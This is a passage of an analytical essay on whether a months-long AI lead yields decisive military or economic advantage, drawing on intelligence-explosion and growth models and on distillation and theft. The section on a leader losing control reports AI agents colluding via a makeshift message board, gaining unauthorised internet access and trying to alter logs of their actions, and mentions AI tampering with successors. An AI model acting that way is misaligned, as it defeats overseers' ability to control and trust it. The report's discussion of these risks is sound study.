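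Suppose that limit is nine doublings, or 512 times the starting quality. The leader reaches it in month 17, when its software is about 24 times as good as the rival's. The rival reaches the same limit in month 21, which ends the leader's advantage. The leader is at least three times ahead for almost nine months, more than twice the lag. An intelligence explosion could therefore give the leader an enormous lead but leave it with no advantage once the rival catches up, unless it has used the lead to make a lasting gain by then.

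The leader may also struggle to complete the loop fast enough. Ord calls the time each loop takes the *generation time*. If each generation is three times as good as the last and takes three months to produce, a rival four months behind is usually one generation back and sometimes two, so the leader is three or nine times ahead. If a generation takes one month, the rival is four generations back and the leader is 81 times ahead. Ord proves that capability can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however much each generation improves on the last.

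Long training runs would therefore keep competitors closer to the leader. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model can be improved this way.

Ord also notes that many economic models of the process describe AI that needs less computing power to run but doesn't become more intelligent, which he calls a "labour explosion". In such a model, a tenfold lead lets the leader run ten times as many equally good AI researchers on the same number of chips. A rival with ten times as many chips could match the leader. A lead in intelligence would be harder to offset, since a million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. Ord treats the labour explosion as something like a lower bound, because a developer could also use its AI workers to make the AI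 smarter.

### What mere months might buy

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner limits his claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" to a rapid intelligence explosion. For superintelligence more generally, he writes of a lead of "a year or two or three".

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate those longer leads. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition had weapons he estimates were 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a short lead in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons.

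If military technology advances ten times faster than usual, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress. A four-month lead equals just over three years, and would equal 20 only if technology advanced 60 times faster than usual. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained people to use them long before the war began. A state that has designed the weapons of 2050 while its rival has designed those of 2030 gains no advantage on the battlefield until it builds what it has designed.

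Aschenbrenner has two replies. He expects robots to take over manufacturing, which would shorten the time needed to build the weapons. He also suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, before anyone deploys them widely. They could shut down a rival's forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or design biological weapons. Hacking best suits a lead of months because it requires no factories. But it would be another version of the splendid first cyber strike, and even a far more skilled attacker would struggle to confirm that it had missed nothing.

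Much of this is argument by analogy and illustration. AI several generations ahead could plausibly do things a rival doesn't expect, but no one yet knows how many generations a four-month lead would contain.

### Kokotajlo's shorter leads

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a short lead could be enough for one project to dominate, even without a sudden explosion. Kokotajlo accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He disagreed with the many people who concluded from such predictions that no single project would get far enough ahead to dominate.

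He first asked how large a lead a state would have needed in the past to conquer the world. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 percent of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. If 30 years was enough then, and change is now 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough now.

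No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo also had to explain why an AI project might gain an equivalent lead. Britain had tried to keep its new machines secret, but an entire economy is hard to guard for decades. An AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than spying and leaks would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to make a bomb. A project that kept its own discoveries private while using everyone else's public ones would pull further ahead, even if the rest of the world was inventing more. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

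A few months later he realized that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival can discover 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead. If research speeds up tenfold for everyone, the rival can discover 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

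Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its ideas private, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If the leader makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research, most of its acceleration is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

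The flaw was his claim that the leader had a reasonable chance of *keeping* its lead for several years. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology. He also thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion below the review, he tentatively predicted that such an advantage was more likely this time than in the past. But he agreed that his core argument had been overturned, and that the more widely research is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to dominate.

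One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". If it does, a general speed-up by itself neither creates nor destroys the advantage, because a lead of 300 ideas is the same size however quickly the ideas are found. The leader must still make more private discoveries than its rival.

If a company's own AI made nearly all of its discoveries, little of its acceleration would come from advances it shares with rivals, and its lead could become very large. The company would still have to keep its secrets, since a rival that copied the model weights would gain the automated researchers too. This claim is narrower than Kokotajlo's original one, and it depends on whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

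### Has the acceleration begun?

AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison.

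These figures measure how much AI the companies use and don't establish how much faster the models improve. A company can produce several times as much code and still wait for the same experiments. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic was judging its own model, but a company eager to impress investors would have little reason to understate the speed-up.

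Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself without more people or computing power. Let r be the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1 percent more research effort. Let u be the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and s the number of points a model gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

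r × u × s > 1.

They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and s to be 6.5, from the relation between computing power and ECI scores. Then u must exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured u directly. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the ECI had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely too high, partly because research depends on computing power as well as labour. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it appears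 to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper lists, but doesn't use, one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent, below the 9 percent implied by the engineers' reports. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

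A loop that isn't self-sustaining can still widen a lead. With r at 1, u at 0.09 and s at 6.5, the product is about 0.6. If each unit of progress eventually brings 0.6 more, which brings 0.36 more, and so on, the total approaches 2.5 units. A rival with weaker AI might have a product of 0.3, for a total of about 1.4. With equal staff and computers, the leader would then progress about 75 percent faster. This calculation is simple, and its inputs are uncertain.

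Chan and colleagues also consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. If compute and data don't run short and the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, the outcome depends only on r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, and the tenfold speed-up in 17 months is based on these estimates. For two of the three areas, however, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1.

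In the model, r is the ratio λ/β. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2 to the power λ, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. Ord explains that economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration would disappear. Researchers estimate the two numbers together, so a lower λ might come with a different β, but the tenfold speed-up clearly depends on an unusual result.

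Computing power may be an even bigger obstacle. Limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if the experiments needed to find better methods must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled because researchers can already learn something about large models from small ones. If large experiments are necessary, the developer with the most chips may pull ahead, regardless of who automates research first.

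*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which higher output also funds more research. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated. A rival would have more time to respond on a six-year path than on the 17-month path, but a four-month lag could still become a large gap near the end.

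### Who expects it soon

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI is starting to speed up its own development. He notes that AI could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours in 2026, and that much of an AI researcher's job consists of tasks that take a few hours. He puts the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

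Clark's forecast isn't directly a forecast of an explosion, because a system that can build its successor may not build it much faster than people would. In August 2025, METR asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was that the growth of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters. These estimates predate most of the evidence from 2026 and might be higher now. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers still divided over whether such an explosion is possible and when it might come.

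If the acceleration comes, it may begin in only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration everywhere at once. AI can improve quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, while other abilities lag. The leader might then open a wide gap in cyber attack but only a narrow one in commanding armies or making missile parts.

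Some of the early gains could also be brief. Suppose a training process uses equal amounts of computing power on two steps. If AI makes one step need almost no computing power but can't improve the other, the total falls by nearly half and then stops falling. However fast the improvement comes, it gives the leader at most a twofold advantage in efficiency, and a rival can then catch up by making the same improvement. A lasting acceleration requires AI to keep improving the parts that limit research.

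### A leader that loses control

A wide gap benefits the leader only if its AI systems do what it wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes this less likely. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's AI capabilities stay below the highest level it can handle safely. The developer must be able to stop when tests show that it is about to exceed that level, but a developer that fears losing its lead may carry on.

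They add that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in their own work, before the next one replaces it. In the accelerating example above, the first doubling takes four and a half months and the ninth takes about 15 days, so the developer would have the least time to check its most powerful systems.

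People would also do less of the work. Chan and colleagues warn that human researchers could lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults, and that AI with the wrong goals could tamper with its successors. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had assigned cyber tests and meant to work separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to alter the records of their actions. An intelligence explosion would produce systems far more capable than those agents.

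If the leader lost control of such systems, it might gain no advantage, and its lead would not matter to either country. People disagree about how likely this is. AI could speed up safety research too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that more capable systems are useful to the people who study them. But they point out that much safety research consists of testing whether systems are dangerous, which accomplishes little if nobody is willing to stop when a system fails.

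Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously but draws the opposite lesson, that a democratic alliance needs a larger lead so that it has time to be careful. He suggests that the leader might have to "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which a two-year lead would allow.

In the same example, the leader is four months ahead. If it paused for two months, it would be about four times ahead, instead of ten times, when it reached the level it could otherwise have reached in month 16. A six-month delay would put it two months behind, unless the rival also slowed down.

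## Case: economic growth that widens the gap

A rival that catches up in AI may still be poorer than the leader. While it is ahead, the leader can use its better AI to produce more, spend part of the extra income on chips, power stations and factories, and use those to produce more again. By the time the rival's AI is equally good, the rival has fewer chips to run it on and fewer factories for it to direct. The leader's economic advantage therefore outlasts its technical one and might even grow.

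The Industrial Revolution is the usual precedent for growth that widens the gap between countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, the Council of Economic Advisers notes that most economies grew at similarly slow rates until the industrialising countries began to grow faster, and asks whether AI could cause a second divergence. The gap has been narrowing over the last 25 years because many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones.

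The Council lists estimates that AI will raise output by about 1 to 45 percent, mostly over about ten years. If one of two equally rich countries gained the full 45 percent and the other gained nothing, the first would be less than one and a half times as rich as the second. These estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. For AI that can do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy grows by 45 percent *a year*.

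### When the rival starts growing too

Suppose two economies each start at size 100. The leader gets Hanson's kind of AI and grows by 45 percent in the first year, while its rival grows by 3 percent. After that year the rival has the same AI, and both grow by 45 percent a year.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 145 | 103 | 42 | 1.41 |
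| 2 | 210 | 149 | 61 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 641 | 455 | 186 | 1.41 |

The difference in wealth keeps growing, but once the growth rates are equal, the leader stays 1.41 times as rich as the rival. With a lag of four months, it would be only 1.12 times as rich. The lag would have to last more than 13 years for the leader to become a hundred times as rich.

The result is very different if larger economies grow faster. Start again from the sizes in year 1, and let each economy's growth rate depend on its own size, so that an economy of 100 grows at 10 percent a year and one of 145 at 14.5 percent. Both growth rates then rise continuously:

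| Years after parity | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 103 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 257 | 149 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 527 | 212 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1,115 | 270 | 4.1 |
| 6.5 | 2,522 | 312 | 8.1 |

The rival follows the same curve about 2.8 years behind, so the ratio between them grows for the same reason as in an accelerating intelligence explosion. The formula gives the leader infinite wealth just before year 7, so it must stop being accurate some time before then.

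Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought uses this kind of formula in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He expects it to apply because AI and robots that do all kinds of work would let a country turn extra output into extra workers, which it normally can't do. The new workers would then produce the output to pay for still more. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

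### Two blocs and three gaps

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026) presents the most detailed model of this process. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in a useful amount of time. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing and what the follower can do about it, so a very large gap that is closing doesn't qualify.

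The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks three gaps between them: x in the quality of technology, z in how widely each bloc uses AI, and h in hardware such as chips and data centres. A fourth gap, y, is in income per person. Each is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change every year as follows (the letters are simplified from Sytsma's):

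change in x = a·x + b·min(z, h)

change in z = c·x − d·z − t·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = m·y − e·h

In the first equation, a is negative if the follower copies technology faster than the leader extends its lead, and positive if better AI helps the leader pull further ahead. The b term represents learning from use, which counts only the AI that a bloc has the hardware to run. In the second equation, better technology leads to wider use (c), the follower catches up in use (d), and a shortage of hardware holds the leader back (t). In the third equation, richer blocs build more hardware (m), while the follower gradually closes the hardware gap (e). If investment adjusts quickly, y is x plus the smaller of z and h.

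An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive a, and the gaps then grow whatever the other numbers are. But they can also grow when a is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the condition is

b × c > |a| × d.

The left side combines the two steps of a loop in which using AI improves it and better AI gets more use. The right side combines the two ways the follower catches up. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, b and c are 0.9, a is −0.2, and d is 0.2. The technology gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it, but the gap widens because the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04.

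If hardware is scarce, the loop runs through investment instead. Higher income buys more chips, which let the leader use more AI, learn more from it and earn more. The gap widens if

b × m > |a| × (e − m).

A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, because the richer bloc can more easily afford to relieve it.

### How often the gap became extreme

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He counted the runs in which the income gap reached a hundredfold within 20 years and was still growing. With a hundredfold gap, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's annual income. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap in 20 years.

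The share of runs that reached this mark depended on how long the head start lasted and how fast investment responded to higher productivity:

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the system was stable, so the gap would eventually close. This share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In the other runs the gap grew, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years through an intelligence explosion, with some runs taking only three, and about 14.5 years through accumulation (the two loops that work without an explosion).

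A head start eight times longer raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points. In this model, the outcome depends most on whether the feedback is stronger than the follower's ability to catch up. If it is, any lead grows, and a longer lead mainly makes the extreme gap arrive sooner. Otherwise, even a two-year head start fades.

The 40 to 60 percent depends on how many runs included an intelligence explosion, so it isn't a probability that AI will produce such a gap. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold, 1,942 included an explosion. Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of all runs, or 2,500, should have included one by assumption. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold, compared with about 5 percent of the others. If only a tenth of the runs had included an explosion, the overall share would have been about 13 percent.

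The model also doesn't directly test what happens when a rival reaches the same AI a few months later. During the head start, the leader gains ground for outside reasons, and the follower need not have matched the leader's AI when it ends. Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.5 for *a* from a case in which only the leader automates AI research and a quarter of the resulting speed-up survives imitation. He kept the value of *a* fixed for 20 years, which leaves out a rival that automates its own research four months later and eventually catches up. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but stay finite instead of growing forever.

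The accumulation runs are better evidence about a rival with equal AI, because they don't require the leader's technological lead to keep growing by itself. But they are rare and depend on how much AI improves through use. Sytsma let b and c range from 0 to 1 because no data exist to narrow them.

### Why an early response works better

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do. In one policy, "full-stack denial", it tries to slow the leader's research and to restrict its chips, supplies and construction. The follower started this policy when the leader was already five times as rich. The table gives the share of runs in which the policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years:

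| Strength of the policy | Accumulation | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |

A second policy, which limited where the leader could sell and use its AI, did much worse. Even its strong version worked in only 19.3 percent of accumulation runs and 0.8 percent of explosion runs.

Acting earlier helped, and Sytsma concludes that early, weak measures work better than late, strong ones. Steady feedback doubles the logarithm of the income ratio at each step, which squares the ratio, so it grows from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. If each step takes three years and there is no policy response, the leader is 256 times as rich after nine years. A weak policy that begins at a ratio of 2 and stretches each step to four years delays this to year 12. A strong policy that begins at a ratio of 16, in year 6, and stretches the last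 step to five years delays it only to year 11. The weak policy causes a longer delay because it slows three steps instead of one.

Acting early helped most clearly in the explosion runs, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it began early enough. In the accumulation runs, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, so a follower facing that kind of growth could wait if it was able to act forcefully later. It might not be able to, because denial works only if the leader needs something the follower controls, and a fast-growing leader may find other suppliers. A follower that reacts to every early lead will also sometimes waste resources on a response it didn't need, since some gaps close by themselves.

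### What one country would need to outgrow the rest

Davidson asks a harder question than Sytsma, whether one country could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. He tentatively concludes that it could, if several conditions hold.

The first condition is that the country, or its trading bloc, already produces more than half of the world's output. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so their combined output is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off at that size, the rest of the world would outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

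The leading country must also be able to manage without trading with the others. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If the leader still had more than half of the world's remaining output, it could recover and pull ahead, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually and accept slower growth for a while.

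Davidson is least sure about the third condition, that the leader stops others from copying its technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting inventions that others had paid for. A country that sells robots can't stop its customers from taking them apart, and one that sells access to its AI makes distillation possible. The leader's companies would want to make these sales, so its government would have to ban the sales and accept a lower national income in return for a larger share of world income.

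Trade would also put much of the new industry abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to earn the most by directing, for example, German workers in German factories. The first advanced robots might then be in Germany, where they would build the next ones and the German government could tax them. He thinks the most likely way to avoid this is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries out. A small group that had seized power could also impose the necessary restrictions.

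Sytsma's model represents copying by single numbers and leaves out trade in goods. It also assumes that both blocs save the same share of their income, which matters a great deal because the growth loop depends on investment. In the first growth example, the leader's economy was 145 and the rival's 103 when the rival caught up in AI. If the leader invested 20 percent of its income and the rival 30 percent, the leader would invest 29 and the rival about 31, so the poorer rival would add more machines each year.

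### Who has more factories at parity

Kokotajlo had claimed that leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research, and in a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* he applies the same reasoning to copying products. He argues that by the time human engineers elsewhere had taken a new product apart and reproduced it, it would be obsolete. Davidson replies that the engineers would have AI too, so copying should speed up as much as inventing. They agree that whether copying can keep pace depends on how good the other countries' AI is at the time. Davidson accepts that AI six months behind might be too weak to keep up during a rapid explosion.

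He points out, however, that other countries will get AI about as good as the leader's once the software explosion reaches its limit. If industry still has years of fast growth ahead, they can catch up. The leader must therefore own more than half of the world's useful physical capital (machines, factories and robots) before the others' AI catches up. After that, whichever side has more capital builds more, learns more from building and improves faster.

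This condition shows how much a given lag is worth. If the rest of the world's capital stays constant, a leader needs the following:

| Leader's share of world capital | Doublings to reach half | Lag needed if capital doubles yearly | Doubling time needed with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 19 months | 3.8 months |
| 10% | 3.2 | 38 months | 1.9 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 80 months | 0.9 months |

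In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Damon Binder estimates that an economy could double roughly every year if labour were free. He calculates this from records of what each industry buys from the others. At that speed, a lead of a few months wouldn't be nearly enough to outgrow the rest of the world, even for a country that starts with a quarter of the world's capital. Kokotajlo expects much faster growth. He thinks even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He also gives more than a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying nanomachines in under three months. Davidson says it is hard to know whether capital could double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. Neither has evidence from a real economy that grew nearly this fast.

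A short lag also weakens the leader's bargaining position with companies it needs. Davidson's example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. If ASML expects a second developer to have equally good AI in six months, it can refuse a poor offer from the first and wait. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI would get what it needs anyway, perhaps by buying the company or hiring away its staff, while Davidson thinks replacing ASML's machines would take months.

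The leader in AI may not be the country with the most factories. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, considers whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Sytsma likewise suggests that China could gain an advantage without having the best models, through its ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI on a large scale. If a larger industrial base grows faster, a rival that reaches human-level AI second but has more factories would outgrow the country that got there first.

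### Where growth stops

Growth that depends on size can't continue forever, because machines need energy and materials. Binder argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier, but he also discusses thermodynamic limits on the speed of physical growth. Davidson expects a leader with 90 percent of world output to stop growing when it reaches the limits of technology. The others would then catch up.

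To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use its temporary wealth to acquire something in fixed supply. Davidson's main candidate is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. If each country claimed a share in proportion to its economy, a leader that briefly made up 90 percent of the world economy could permanently hold 90 percent of the solar system's energy. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything, or whether other countries would let it.

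Great wealth might also bring less power than Davidson assumes. In the same LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also gain a huge lead in technology, which would probably let it disarm its rivals at some point. The country would have to stay ahead economically until it had invented and built the necessary weapons.

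## A rival who obtains the same model months later

A country that wants to outgrow its rival, or to build weapons the rival can't match, has to keep its lead in AI until the work is done. It can lose the lead in three ways. The rival may develop an equally good model, learn from the leader's model through distillation, or steal the model weights. All of these count as catching up, but they give the rival different things at different times:

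| Route | What the rival gets | How late | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | An equal model and the knowledge to build the next one | Months to years | Whatever the leader has already done with its own model |
| Distillation | Training data that passes on some of the leader's abilities | Months after the leader lets outsiders use the model | The model itself and the rest of the training process |
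| Theft | The whole model | Any time after training, even before release | The method for building the next one, and chips to run it on |

### Developing an equal model

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that diminishing returns to computing power make following easier than leading, a point they take from the AI policy researchers Miles Brundage and Grace Werner. If each new level of capability requires ten times as much computing power as the last, a leader with ten times its rival's chips is only one level ahead, and would need a hundred times as many to be two levels ahead.

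The computing power and skill needed to reach a given level of AI capability also fall quickly once someone has reached it, even though building the best model of the day takes more and more computing power. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described this pattern in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. GPT-3 was expensive and difficult for OpenAI to build but is now very easy to recreate. Toner expects that a dangerous capability that only a few companies have at first will be within reach of many groups two to five years later.

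A state with fewer chips can therefore wait until the same model takes less computing to train. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at roughly three-quarters and China's at 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. If the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a country with a fifth of the chips can repeat the leader's work after about 18 months. If it falls to a tenth every year, the wait is about 8 months.

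### The measured lags

Actual followers have been faster than that. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated in May 2026 that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. In July 2026, AISI put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, measured only on cyber tasks. Researchers calculate this kind of lag by taking an open model's current performance and finding when a leading model first reached that level.

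A lag of four to seven months makes a sizeable difference in cyber attack capability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, then by the earlier formula for turning a lag into a gap, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's.

Chips may still matter despite the difference between 4 months and 18. A country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to how many are used to train one model, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. They may have found more efficient methods, or saved work by distilling American models.

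Open weights also shorten the lag for countries that don't develop AI. A government with no AI industry can download the same Chinese model as everyone else, which puts it about as far behind the leader as that model is. A leader that worries only about Chinese labs may overlook a dozen other states that reach the same cyber threshold on the same day.

Neither estimate measures the lag between two governments, or between the best models that companies keep to themselves. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner notes that AI companies sometimes automate their own work with models they haven't released. Let p be the lag between public releases, and let h and j be the number of months for which the leader and the rival use a model before releasing it. The true lag is

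p + h − j.

If a rival releases a matching model 4 months after the leader, but the leader had held its model back for 3 months and the rival for 1, the real gap is 6 months. If the leader had held back for 1 month and the rival for 6, the rival was a month ahead. The public lag could be wrong in either direction, and secrecy on both sides makes it less reliable when a government would most want to know the real gap.

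Tests can also mislead, because a developer can train a model to do well on popular ones, and it may then look closer to the frontier than it is on unfamiliar work. The best open Chinese model also may not be the best Chinese model. Elbaum cites a public ranking, Arena, in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. That difference in score could represent weeks or years of work, depending on how fast scores are rising.

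### Learning from the leader's answers

Even if a leader keeps its weights secure, a rival can use the model's answers for distillation, because every paying customer receives them. Toner reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

At 1,000 words each, these exchanges would total 16 billion words, less than 1 percent of the trillions used to train a leading model. They may still be very valuable, since good examples of difficult work are scarce, but a company that has them still needs the rest of the training text, a training method and chips. Toner says that distillation lets Chinese developers speed up or skip some phases of training, but that it can't be used to steal a model wholesale.

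Elbaum's example of cheap distillation needs the same caution. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent $600 on a model that followed instructions about as well as one that had cost far more. But they started from one of Meta's Llama models, which Elbaum says cost $82,000 to train, so the $600 covered only the final stage.

Elbaum and Toner disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Elbaum thinks it is highly likely to explain a significant part, because China's main shortage is computing power, which distillation saves. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main cause. She stresses that Chinese researchers are innovative and that other kinds of theft and leakage may matter at least as much. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* describes research suggesting that Chinese companies used the written-out reasoning of American models to improve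 their own models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The researchers call that evidence "suggestive but inconclusive".

The answer matters for a leader that is considering keeping its best model secret, because a rival can't distil a model it can't query. If distillation explains most of the four-month lag, the rival will fall further behind once the leader stops selling access. If Chinese developers would have reached the same level without distillation, the leader will lose its customers and gain little time.

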